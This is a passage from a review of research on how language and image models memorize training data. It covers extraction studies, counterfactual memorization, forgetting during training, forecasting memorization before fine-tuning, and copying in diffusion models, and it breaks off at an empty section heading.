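Popular books probably score highly because so many copies and quotations of them exist elsewhere. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations widely copied online. *Hubble* provides some evidence that popularity alone makes little difference. When Wei and colleagues included passages from popular and unpopular old books the same number of times in the training data, the smaller model memorized them about equally and the larger one memorized the popular ones only slightly better. Meta has not released Llama 3.1's training data, so outside researchers cannot count the copies of *Harry Potter* in it.

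Models of similar size can differ widely in how much of the same book they reproduce, which the book's popularity cannot explain. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more of particular books than older ones of similar size. Developers may have trained on the books a different number of times or deduplicated them differently, but the study could not separate these causes.

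## From 2021: memorized text that is rare, not repeated

Most of the text that researchers extract from language models appears many times in the training data, so extraction reveals little about whether models also memorize text that appears only once. Counterfactual memorization measures how much training on a document changes a model's accuracy on it, which largely removes the effect of copies. Zhang and colleagues introduced the measure for language models in 2021 and used it to look for memorized rare text in news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia.

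They took about 2.1 million documents from each source. They trained each 112-million-parameter model for 60 passes through its random quarter of the documents.

### News reports, templates and odd formats

On the news articles, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in text they had trained on and 31.1% in new text. The average memorization score was therefore about 0.165, but individual scores varied widely:

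| Document in the news set | Score |
|---|---|
| Announcement entirely in capital letters | 0.65 |
| Page mixing English and Arabic | 0.58 |
| Recipe with a long list of ingredients | 0.58 |
| Report about a Texas student's suspension | 0.28 |
| Automated notice about new share options | 0.04 |

The share-options notice scores low for the same reason as the invented software licence. A website published almost the same notice for many companies. About 38,000 articles had at least one near-duplicate, and those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39). Verbatim recall, by contrast, tends to increase with the number of near-duplicates.

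Zhang and colleagues read examples at different scores rather than calculating how atypical each document was. The highest-scoring examples had capital letters, tables, lists and mixed languages. Next were reports of specific events, which contain names, quotations and details found in few other articles. Whole websites followed the same pattern. Documents from the United Nations' digital library and a television listings site scored high, while pages generated for each American postal code from a single template scored very low.

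Sixty passes is far more than large models usually make, and accuracy on new text began to fall after about five. Memorization scores rose with further training, so these results show which documents a small model memorizes when it sees them repeatedly, even if the dataset contains only one copy of each.

### Why the hardest texts score low

Zhang and colleagues also compared memorization with what they called simplicity, the sum of the two accuracies whose difference is the memorization score. Three invented cases show how the two are related:

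| Text | Accuracy after training on it | Accuracy without it | Simplicity | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 1.85 | 0.05 |
| Intermediate | 80% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Hard | 12% | 8% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

In all three datasets, memorization was highest for texts of intermediate difficulty. The easiest texts scored low because models could predict them without having trained on them, and the hardest because even models that had trained on them failed to learn them. Many of the hardest texts were badly formatted or in foreign languages.

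This peak is partly due to arithmetic, since the difference between two accuracies cannot exceed their sum. The "hardest" text is also text that models still predict poorly after training on it. A random string that a model learned perfectly but could not otherwise predict at all would have a simplicity of 1 and count as intermediate. The peak therefore does not show that unpredictable text is safe from memorization. Foreign-language text appears at both extremes, with high scores where the models learned it and low scores where they did not.

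### Effects on other documents

In Feldman's theory, memorizing a rare example is useful if it helps with new examples of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by measuring how much each training document changed the models' accuracy on each held-out document. No single training document made much difference to accuracy on most held-out documents.

The strongest effects came from copies. One held-out article was identical to a training article and had the same web address except for "http" in place of "https". Somewhat weaker effects occurred between different reports of the same event, such as two accounts of an ice hockey game. These reports are closer to the useful singletons in Feldman's theory, but the two hockey accounts also shared much of their wording.

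Only training documents with fairly high memorization scores had a large effect on any held-out document, but the largest effects were much weaker above a score of 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the documents above 0.4 were low-quality text, which a model can learn only by memorizing and which helps with nothing else, like the outliers in Feldman's theory. The held-out set was also much smaller than the training set, so it may have contained nothing similar to these documents. These results support the theory less strongly than the pairs of images that Feldman and Zhang found, because so many of the strong links were between copies.

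### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

Prashanth and colleagues started from text that models actually reproduce. They used a list of all the 32-token continuations that the Pythia models complete verbatim from a deduplicated version of their training data, and sorted it into the three categories of recitation, reconstruction and recollection:

| Category | 70-million-parameter model | 12-billion-parameter model | Increase |
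|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation (more than five copies) | 362,550 (88.1%) | 1,566,369 (83.7%) | 4.3 times |
| Reconstruction (simple template) | 30,430 (7.4%) | 55,114 (2.9%) | 1.8 times |
| Recollection (everything else) | 18,468 (4.5%) | 249,733 (13.3%) | 13.5 times |

Recitation accounts for most of the reproduced text at both model sizes, but recollection grows fastest with size. Reconstruction grows little because even the smallest model can continue most counting and repeating patterns.

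Prashanth and colleagues based the threshold of five copies on a finding about perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Among passages with few copies, those that a model reproduced had much lower perplexity than those it did not. The difference was greatest at six copies and nearly disappeared for heavily repeated passages, probably because the model predicts almost all of those well. They also tried thresholds of one and ten copies, but neither was better at predicting what a model would reproduce.

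Low perplexity is partly another sign of memorization, since a model can reproduce a passage only if it gives the right tokens a high probability. The results for a passage's opening are more informative. Among passages with five copies or fewer, models were more likely to reproduce those with an unusual opening and a predictable continuation. Prashanth and colleagues explain that an unusual opening often has only one continuation in the training data, so it identifies the passage. Models were less likely to reproduce passages containing rare tokens, which start with a low probability that training has to raise further before the model will choose them.

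Many of the recollected passages, including Bible verses, court rulings and repetitive code, are not very unusual. A verse with four exact copies may have many more near-matches in slightly different translations. But passages with more near-matches were no more likely to be recollected. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the models learned the small differences between versions.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?*, questioned whether recollection is a separate kind of memorization. They trained small image-recognition networks to identify a passage's category from the attention weights of Pythia models, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The networks correctly identified about 67% of recollected passages and mistook another 18% for reconstructed ones. A simpler division had three categories: "guess", for passages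 whose continuation largely follows from the prompt; "recall", for all other reproduced passages; and text the model had not memorized. With these, the networks correctly identified about 90% of each category.

Dentan and colleagues present evidence that models use similar attention patterns to reproduce rare and repeated passages. They conclude that memorization from only a few copies "may be illusory", but the evidence doesn't show how many copies a model needed to learn either kind. Their results do suggest that the recollection category includes some guesses. One recollected passage is a list of software libraries with nearly identical names, most of which a model could predict from the prompt.

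### Rare words

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization in bits. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, since a text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. They subtracted the bits needed with the trained model from the bits needed with a reference model that represents general knowledge:

unintended memorization = log₂ p(text under the model) − log₂ p(text under the reference)

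A negative result counts as zero. For example, if a text takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 60 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 40 bits of it. The advantage score of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues is the same kind of comparison, but with a different reference.

General knowledge doesn't help predict random strings, so the reference for them was the known probability of each string. The models could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter on such strings. For ordinary text, the reference was a larger model trained on a much larger dataset that included the same passages. Because this larger model may also have memorized some of a passage, the measure can underestimate memorization.

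Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more text than it could store, to find out which passages a model memorizes most. The text came from an English web dataset, cut into 64-token passages with all duplicates removed. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold about 72 million bits. The paper gives the number of passages as 2¹⁶ (65,536) in some places and 260,000 in another. With 260,000, the model had room for about 4 bits per token, so it could not memorize every passage in full.

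They scored each passage by how rare its words were:

rarity = average over the passage's words of log(number of passages / number of times the word occurs)

A word that occurs once per passage on average adds nothing to this score, while a word that occurs only a few times in the whole dataset adds a lot. Among passages with measurable memorization, those with rarer words were much more heavily memorized. Of the 20 most memorized passages, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The passage with the rarest words was in Japanese and ranked third for memorization, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token.

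This agrees with the high scores that Zhang and colleagues found for multilingual pages. However, Japanese text is atypical only because the dataset was meant to be English, and a large model trained on many languages would have plenty of other Japanese to learn from. The result is also little evidence of whether models memorize a rare surname in an otherwise ordinary English sentence.

Another problem is how long the model was trained. Morris and colleagues trained their models on random strings for a million steps of 2,048 examples each. If they trained this model for as long, it saw every passage thousands of times, even though the dataset contained only one copy. The experiment is good evidence that a small model with limited capacity, trained with many passes over its data, is more likely to memorize passages with rare words, but it is much weaker evidence about a large model that sees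 a passage once. In the group's experiments with larger training sets, models completed training passages hardly more often than new ones, but a model's average recall can be close to zero even if it has memorized a few unusual passages.

### Common tokens and final loss

In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) report what looks like the opposite result, that frequent sequences are easier to memorize than rare ones. They trained versions of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) with an adjustable objective. A setting of 0 gives ordinary training, and higher settings add a second penalty that pushes the model towards confident predictions of its training text.

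They divided training passages into three equal groups by the average frequency of their tokens. They then gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and measured its loss on the next 16. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text, so lower is better:

| Average token frequency | Loss at setting 0 | Loss at setting 0.8 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
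| High | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Middle | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
| Low | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

Passages with rare tokens had the highest loss at both settings, which is why Zhang and Emami call them harder to memorize. But their loss also fell the most. The middle group had the lowest loss, so loss didn't decrease steadily as token frequency rose.

Common tokens are easier to predict whether or not a model has seen the passage. Zhang and Emami did not compare these passages with similar ones outside the training data, so their loss figures combine memorization with general knowledge of English. The reduction in the last column compares two ways of training on the same passages, so it does not measure the effect of training on those passages either.

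An invented example shows how the choice of measure can reverse the ranking. Suppose a model trains on two passages, one with common words and one with rare words:

| Passage | Bits needed without training on it | Bits needed after training on it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Rare words | 60 | 35 | 25 |

The passage with common words has the lower final loss, and the model is about a million times more likely to generate it, but the model has learned five times as much about the passage with rare words. Ranking passages by final loss therefore favours common text, while ranking them by gain over a baseline can favour rare text because the model has more to learn about it.

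The same distinction helps explain why Prashanth and colleagues found that rare tokens make recall less likely, while Morris and colleagues found that rare words are associated with more memorization. Exact recall depends on the final probability, and the measure in bits depends on the gain. The two studies also used very different models and amounts of training, which may explain some of the difference.

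None of the three groups in *Memory Dial* was close to verbatim recall. Even if the loss figures are totals for all 16 tokens, a loss of 27.21 corresponds to a probability of about 1.5 in a trillion. The groups also don't show how often each passage occurred, because a passage made of common words can be unique. In a separate test, Zhang and Emami found that the loss on passages that occurred exactly once also fell as they raised the setting, from 3.42 to 2.94. That test had no comparison group of unseen text either.

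### How common is the continuation?

Even an exact match with a passage that occurs once may owe little to memorization. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, tested this without training any extra models. They compared the probability of a continuation after its true opening with its average probability after 5,000 random openings from the training data:

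ratio = p(continuation after its own opening) / average p(continuation after a random opening)

A continuation that is likely after many different openings has a low ratio. The name in "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", for instance, had a ratio of only 3, while the much rarer "Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358 in its own passage.

They tested the largest OPT and Llama models on passages that would pass an ordinary extraction test. Between 55% and 90% of these passages failed the new test, and the share was highest among four-token names of people, places and organizations. Among passages that occurred exactly once in The Pile and that the models could reproduce, about 40% counted as common. So a text that appears only once in the training data can still be partly predictable.

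On 50 passages from Wikipedia, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, so it is a useful approximation. But it can also be high without memorization when a continuation follows logically from its opening. A model that has only learned to count can easily continue "Item 4001, Item 4002", but the same numbers would be very unlikely after a random opening, so the ratio would be high. The cut-off also depends on which texts Tiwari and colleagues chose as examples of easily predicted text, and it does not guarantee any particular rate of false positives. The figures of 40% and 55–90% could change considerably with a different cut-off.

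### Comparing with similar unseen text

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues get a more direct baseline by applying the same test to training passages and to similar passages that the model cannot have seen. The model's success on the unseen passages shows how often it would reproduce text by prediction alone, without having memorized it.

They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before its training data ended. They compared these with 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the cut-off. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and continued it by greedy decoding:

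| Length of continuation | Exact matches, training passages | False-positive rate from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10-token continuations, the false-positive rate is about 24% of the rate for training text. A study that tested only training passages would have counted all 7.54% as memorized. With 50 tokens, prediction alone almost never produces a match. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which matched older text in the training data.

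The method also works with probabilities. Cooper and colleagues rank the unseen passages by how likely the model is to generate them, then choose an acceptable false-positive rate. With 5,000 unseen passages and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 50th-highest probability. A training passage counts as memorized only if its probability is above that threshold. If the training and unseen passages are comparable, at most 1% of unseen passages would pass on average.

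At a strict false-positive rate, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized. A 50-token continuation needed only about 0.000009, because unseen passages of that length almost never reached that probability. Short continuations produced more matches but less evidence of memorization. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the estimated share of memorized passages, after subtracting false positives, was 1.06% for 10-token continuations and 2.64% for 50-token ones.

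Good comparison text can be hard to find. Cooper and colleagues also compared books in Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. They compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The model had almost certainly trained on the poem, so the researchers removed the quotations before setting the threshold. By this method, the 70-billion-parameter model had memorized 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but only one passage of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct* exceeded its threshold. Some authors have no suitable newer book, so researchers have to use a looser match.

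For the same reason, reproducing a rare string is stronger evidence of memorization than reproducing a predictable one. In the invented contact page example, training on the page made the phone number about 790,000 times more likely, which general knowledge cannot explain. Completing the counting page with a probability of 0.99 is almost no evidence, because the model would probably have done so without training on that page.

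For the same reason, the comparison text should be as unpredictable as the text being tested. Suppose a researcher uses ordinary Wikipedia prose to set a threshold of 0.000009 and then tests a passage full of unusual names. Even if training raised the passage's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻⁸, it would still fall below the threshold. A test calibrated on ordinary prose can therefore miss the rare text whose probability rose most during training.

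## From 2022: how a text seen once stays in a model

Training can greatly raise the probability of a rare text, but a large language model usually trains on such a text only once or a few times, and later updates change the same parameters. In the Pythia models, a text near the start of training is followed by more than 130,000 updates. It isn't obvious why the model should retain anything specific to the text, and studies disagree about how much it retains.

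### Forgetting during training

Early work on forgetting used image classifiers. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) looked for training pictures that a network labelled correctly at one point and wrongly later. Across five training runs, 91.7% of the handwritten digits in MNIST were never forgotten in this way, compared with 31.3% of the more varied photographs in CIFAR-10. The forgotten pictures tended to have unusual features. However, the networks trained on every picture again in each pass, so the study gives little evidence about the effect of a single exposure.

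Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, measured forgetting by the success of a privacy attack. They trained two models on the same data, gave one some extra examples for a limited time, and then continued training both without the extras. They counted the extras as forgotten if an attacker could no longer tell which model had seen them. For an image classifier that trained on the extras ten times, the attack's precision fell to roughly 65% only after ten passes through ImageNet, about 50,000 updates. They also planted strings of random tokens in the training data of a small language model, with 1 to 100 copies of each, and the strings' exposure faded at every number of copies. The texts planted by Wei and colleagues also faded once the insertions stopped, even those with 256 copies.

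The examples that Jagielski and colleagues tested may have remained in the parameters. When the researchers removed all randomness from training, the models did not forget. The researchers suggest that in ordinary training, random differences between runs build up and hide the effect of any one example, so an attacker fails even if the example still has some effect.

### What a single exposure leaves behind

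Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested how much of a passage a model memorizes after seeing it once. They took partly trained Pythia models, inserted a passage from a web page newer than the training data into one batch, and trained for 200 more steps. They measured the longest run of tokens that the model could continue verbatim. With 128 examples per batch, this run averaged only 12 tokens for the 6.9-billion-parameter model at its peak, 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. Smaller batches gave longer runs because each example has more influence on the update. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, so one exposure would have had even less effect.

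They also examined texts that the same model recited although they seemed to be very rare in its training data. All of them fell into four groups:

| Type of text | Share |
|---|---|
| Templates whose variable parts usually appear in the prompt | 54% |
| Variants of other texts, differing in spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| Counting or repeating patterns | 17% |
| Combinations of common patterns | 8% |

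Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorization from one exposure is probably an illusion. When a model seemed to have memorized a text it had seen only once, either the count of exposures had missed near-duplicates, or the model could already produce the text before training on it.

A text can still leave a trace too weak for the model to recite it. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) reports a similar test by Huang on OLMo 2 7B that tracked loss instead of recall. The average loss per token on the inserted text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose, but was still between 2.50 and 2.55 after 200 steps. A model trained without the text stayed near 2.74.

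If the loss settles at 2.52, a typical 50-token passage has become about 60,000 times more likely:

- reduction in total loss: 50 × (2.74 − 2.52) = 11
- increase in probability: e¹¹ ≈ 60,000

But the text's probability is still only about 10⁻⁵⁵, so nobody could extract it. A comparison of losses shows a clear effect that the test by Huang and colleagues would almost entirely miss.

Traces that last much longer appear in averages over many texts. Potts describes measurements of a model's loss on batches from different points in its training. At step 80,000, the batch from step 75,000 had the lowest loss, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. A batch not due until step 100,000 had the highest. So even after 75,000 further steps, the earliest batch was slightly easier to predict than unseen text. A model trained on the same data in a different order did not show this ranking.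 Potts and colleagues use this effect to test whether one model derives from another. The effect is strong evidence that training leaves lasting traces, though a difference in averages does not show how much of any one text the model retains.

Researchers also haven't settled when in training a model retains the most. Huang and colleagues inserted passages 20 to 40 times and found that versions of a model from later in training could recite longer stretches. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models change during training, cites evidence that models absorb the most between 10% and 20% of the way through. Potts reports that in Pythia, the immediate effect of a batch was strongest early in training, but later batches had more lasting effects.

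### Texts that seem to come back

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, make the strongest claim for single exposures. They selected real training texts, not planted ones, that had apparently appeared only once, early in the training of Pythia 1B and another open model, Amber 7B. They excluded any text that shared a run of 30 tokens with another training example, and kept only complex texts, which ordinary file compression could not shrink by more than a fifth.

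At a series of checkpoints (saved versions of the model), they supplied 32 tokens of each text and counted how many token edits would turn the model's continuation into the true next 64 tokens. The counts rose and fell with no overall trend. Models sometimes seemed to forget a text and later recalled it without seeing it again. Because the models never came close to reciting most texts, the flat average is weak evidence that they retain what they have learned.

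To find out whether the missing texts were still in the model, Duan and colleagues took those that needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They added a little random noise to every parameter of the step-10,000 model, repeated this 200 times and kept the best continuation for each text. These continuations were about as close to the true text as the later model's. Noise did not recover texts that the model never recited or had not yet seen. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model did not reliably recover the missing texts either. According to an earlier version of the study, *Uncovering Latent Memories* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2024), the noise was about as large as the changes that training makes over this period. Duan and colleagues conclude that later training alters the parameters much as the noise does, sometimes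 hiding a memory and sometimes revealing it.

The comparison has a weakness. Duan and colleagues chose the "latent" texts because the model later recited them, but they did not choose the unseen texts that way. A partly predictable text would also respond to noise, whether or not the model had trained on it. Two of their published examples, an automated notice directing Spanish speakers to another Ubuntu chat channel and a website disclaimer, probably exist in many slightly different wordings. A search for exact runs of 30 tokens can miss these, so the model may have seen more than one version. The experiment shows that a model can be close to reciting a text that it fails to recite at a given checkpoint. Showing that one exposure was responsible would require a matching model trained without the text.

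The hidden texts also had a much lower loss than the others, so anyone who has the training text can look for hidden texts by checking their probability under the model, without adding noise.

### Why later training may miss a rare text

Eichin and colleagues asked which parts of training help or harm a memorized text. Their method splits the change in a text's loss at each training step into separate effects:

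change in loss = effect of the text itself + effect of other texts + effect of momentum + effect of weight decay

Momentum carries over part of earlier updates, and weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Each effect is the product of three quantities:

effect = − sensitivity × size of the update × alignment

Sensitivity is how strongly the text's loss responds to changes in the parameters. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that lowers the text's loss fastest. It is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if the update raises the loss.

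Suppose a text has a sensitivity of 2, and the update from training on it has a size of 0.1 and an alignment of 0.25. That update lowers the loss on the text by 2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.05. A later update of the same size with an alignment of −0.01 raises the loss by 0.002, so 25 such updates cancel the gain. If later updates have an average alignment of zero, the gain can last indefinitely.

With the simplest training algorithm, a text's own update would have an alignment close to 1. Pythia's algorithm rescales the change to each parameter according to the size of recent changes, which turns the update away from the ideal direction. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter model:

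| Group | Alignment with its own update | Alignment with updates from other data |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text that the model recites (more than five copies) | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, and increasingly so |
| Rare text that the model recites (up to five copies) | About 0.25 | Around zero |
| Text that the model does not recite | About 0.18 | Around zero |

Both kinds of memorized text benefited more from their own updates than the controls did. But other data kept raising the loss on the repeated text, so further copies were needed to bring it back down. Other data had little effect on the rare text. Weight decay also worked against the repeated text throughout training, while its effect on rare text faded in the second half. Most of this damage was in the model's lowest layers, and it was weaker in larger models, which may be why they forget less.

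*Memorization Sinks* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect such a difference. It proves that forgetting depends on how many updates on other examples follow and how similar those examples are to the memorized one. A licence shares phrases with many documents that continue differently, so training on them might make the model forget it. Fewer documents overlap with an unusual text in this way. Eichin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

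Their groups also depend on what the finished model could reproduce. If later training had overwritten a rare text, that text would count as a control. A few such texts would hardly change the control group's average. The results therefore help explain how some rare texts survive, but they don't show how many others the model has lost.

The study is small, with 32 texts per group, and some of its rare texts had more than one copy, up to five. Eichin and colleagues also simulated updates instead of measuring the ones that occurred in training. At each saved checkpoint, they inserted the texts into a batch from the end of the training data and calculated the resulting update. They had to leave out momentum and estimate the rescaling, because Pythia's developers had not saved that information. The models date from 2023, and the largest one analysed has 6.9 billion parameters, so larger and newer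 models may behave differently.

They then tried to remove the memorized texts. Setting about one in 50,000 of the 1-billion-parameter model's internal parameters to zero stopped it from reciting any of the 64 texts, with little effect on its predictions of other text. After they switched off a single attention head, a component that draws information from earlier tokens, the model could recite only five of the repeated texts and one of the rare ones. The model may therefore use some of the same components to recall repeated and rare texts. But the information about each text could remain elsewhere in the model, and the single-head method failed in models of 1.4 billion parameters or more.

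### Forecasts from smaller models and early checkpoints

If developers knew which texts a model would memorize, they could remove them before training. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* tested two low-compute ways to forecast this for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. One was to check which texts a smaller model reproduces, and the other was to check which texts the large model reproduces partway through training. A text counted as memorized if the model continued it exactly for 32 tokens.

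| Predictor | Share of its predictions that were right | Share of the final model's memorized texts that it found |
|---|---|---|
| 70-million-parameter model | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 1.4-billion-parameter model | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9-billion-parameter model | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12-billion-parameter model, 16% of the way through | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12-billion-parameter model, 86% of the way through | 94.3% | 91.6% |

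If a small model reproduces a text, a large one almost certainly will. But a developer with sensitive data needs to know which texts are safe, and predictions based on small or partly trained models miss too many of the texts that the large model will reproduce. An earlier draft reported much better results for the partly trained models because of an analysis error.

The two rows for partly trained models cover only the first 23 million training sequences, which the model had already seen. After 16% of training, it could recite only half of the texts in this set that it could recite at the end. It may have learned some of the others from copies it saw later, and a better language model may also need less information specific to a passage to complete it. So if a model cannot recite a text soon after seeing it, it may still be able to recite it later.

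The alignment measures of Eichin and colleagues improve the forecasts. At step 10,000, a simple classifier that used only each text's loss correctly sorted 84.4% of their 128 texts into memorized and not memorized. Adding the alignment measures raised this to 90.6%. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%. However, half of these texts were memorized, so the task was much easier than finding the few memorized texts in a full training set. Calculating the measures for a whole training set would also take too much computation. *Position* still lists the prediction of specific memorized texts as an open problem.

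### Forecasts before fine-tuning

Memorization is easier to predict for fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller dataset, because the base model already exists and a developer can test how it responds to each text. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) did this with six datasets in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They fine-tuned models for one pass over a million sequences of 128 tokens and counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They excluded sequences that the base model could already complete.

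For each sequence, they calculated three kinds of features:

- **Compressibility:** how far ordinary file compression shrinks the text.
- **Surprise:** the base model's average loss on the text and how much the loss varies between tokens.
- **Ease of fitting:** how strongly the text pulls on the parameters, and how far its loss falls after one training step on that text alone. They discarded each such step before testing the next text.

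They trained a classifier on these features and on the results of one fine-tuning run. The table gives AUC scores for Pythia 1.4B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Memorized | Compressibility | Surprise | Ease of fitting | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.015% | 0.615 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.053% | 0.603 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
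| OpenWebMath | 0.31% | 0.738 | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.983 |
| The Stack (code) | 2.56% | 0.633 | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 4.09% | 0.777 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| Enron (emails) | 4.59% | 0.657 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.985 |

Even with these high scores, the classifier can still raise many false alarms when memorization is rare. Among the 0.1% of web sequences it rated most risky, only about 6% were memorized, although that is 380 times the overall rate. The classifier worked well on datasets and model families it had not been trained on, though WildChat remained harder.

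Borkar and colleagues then removed the riskiest sequences and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B again. Removing a random 10% served as a control:

| Dataset | Memorized, full data | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 1% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% | 0% |
| PG-19 | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0.003% | 0% |
| OpenWebMath | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.45% | 0.01% |
| The Stack | 3.72% | 3.65% | 3.04% | 1.87% |
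| WildChat | 4.87% | 4.54% | 4.32% | 2.90% |

Removing the riskiest 10% changed accuracy on five standard benchmarks by at most 1.7 percentage points. The method works well for exact recitation, but the study did not measure weaker traces of the texts that remained, such as the one in Huang's single-exposure test.

To explain why the classifier misses some texts, Borkar and colleagues divided the memorized sequences into four groups. One group already had a very low loss under the base model, below 0.1 per token. They classed the rest by how much their loss dropped after one training step, compared with sequences of similar starting loss, as fast (the top quarter), moderate or slow (the bottom quarter). In web pages, books, mathematics and code, 39–78% of memorized sequences had a fast drop and only 1–10% a slow one. In WildChat, 21–26% had a slow drop.

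Sequences whose loss starts high and drops little after one training step are the hardest to flag because they look like ordinary text that the model will not memorize. The model seems to memorize them eventually because parts of them recur elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. For each slow-dropping WildChat sequence, Borkar and colleagues counted how often the eight-token fragments of its continuation appeared in other sequences. The median was about 5,600 for sequences that Pythia memorized and 84 for similar sequences that it did not. The one-step test examines each sequence alone, so it cannot detect what the model will learn from fragments in other sequences. Compressibility and duplicate counts alone gave a score of about 0.95 for WildChat when duplicates were left in the data.

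## From 2022: duplicates and outliers in image models

*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, published in December 2022, was the first report that a large image model copied its training data. Research on repetition in language models was already well advanced by then. The paper examined several diffusion models and found clear copies in the output of Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates pictures from written prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same team, puts the rate at 0.5–2% of generated pictures, including those that copied only part of a training image. The first study used captions from the training data as prompts, which makes copying more likely.

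### Extracting duplicated images

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* looked for near-exact copies of whole images. It attacked a version of Stable Diffusion with 890 million parameters, trained on 160 million captioned images. It took the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, 175 million in all. A model normally produces a different picture each time, so the paper flagged any caption for which at least ten of the 500 pictures were nearly identical. Plain grey backgrounds made many unrelated pictures look alike, so it divided each picture into 16 tiles and compared pictures using the matching pair of tiles that differed most.

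The attack recovered 94 training images that met the distance threshold, and checking by eye brought the total to 109. More than half were photographs of a recognizable person. Most had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but the search started from heavily duplicated images and could hardly have found ones with few duplicates. The same attack on Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images.

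Removing duplicates reduced copying only slightly in small image models. Nasr and colleagues generated about a million images from small models trained on CIFAR-10 and found copies of 1,280 of its 50,000 images. They then removed 5,275 near-duplicates, retrained and found 986 copies. The share of the training set that was copied fell from 2.6% to 2.2%, whereas removing exact repeats from text reduced verbatim recall about tenfold. The researchers expect deduplication to work better on large datasets, where they saw a much closer link between duplication and copying.

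### Captions as keys

Somepalli and colleagues found about 50 groups of at least 250 near-identical images in Stable Diffusion's training data and compared the captions within each group. The model reproduced the images only in groups whose captions were also similar.

They tested this by further training Stable Diffusion on small sets of images. The model copied least when every picture had the caption "An image", more when each had its own caption of six random tokens, and most when each had its own description. A specific caption seems to help the model retrieve one particular image, especially if the caption also describes that image.

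The next table shows results for a set of 10,000 web images. A separate network scored how closely each generated picture matched its nearest training image, and scores above 0.5 suggest at least partial copying. Each figure is the score that only the top 5% of generated pictures exceeded. In the rows with duplicates, the model trained on some images five times as often as the rest.

| Training set | Ordinary captions | 20 extra captions per image |
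|---|---|---|
| No duplicates | 0.638 | 0.420 |
| Duplicated images, each copy captioned differently | 0.576 | 0.470 |
| Duplicated images with duplicated captions | 0.663 | 0.470 |

Duplicating images with varied captions led to less copying than no duplication. So counting an image's copies without considering their captions can be misleading.

Somepalli and colleagues also found that when the training set had no duplicates, the model tended to copy simple images, with little variation in brightness and small compressed files (correlations of about −0.3). This is weak evidence that common images are at greater risk, because a simple image, such as a logo on a white background, may look like nothing else in the dataset. The matching network also falsely matched some pictures with plain textures, which would make simple images look more copied than they were.

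### Partly copied templates

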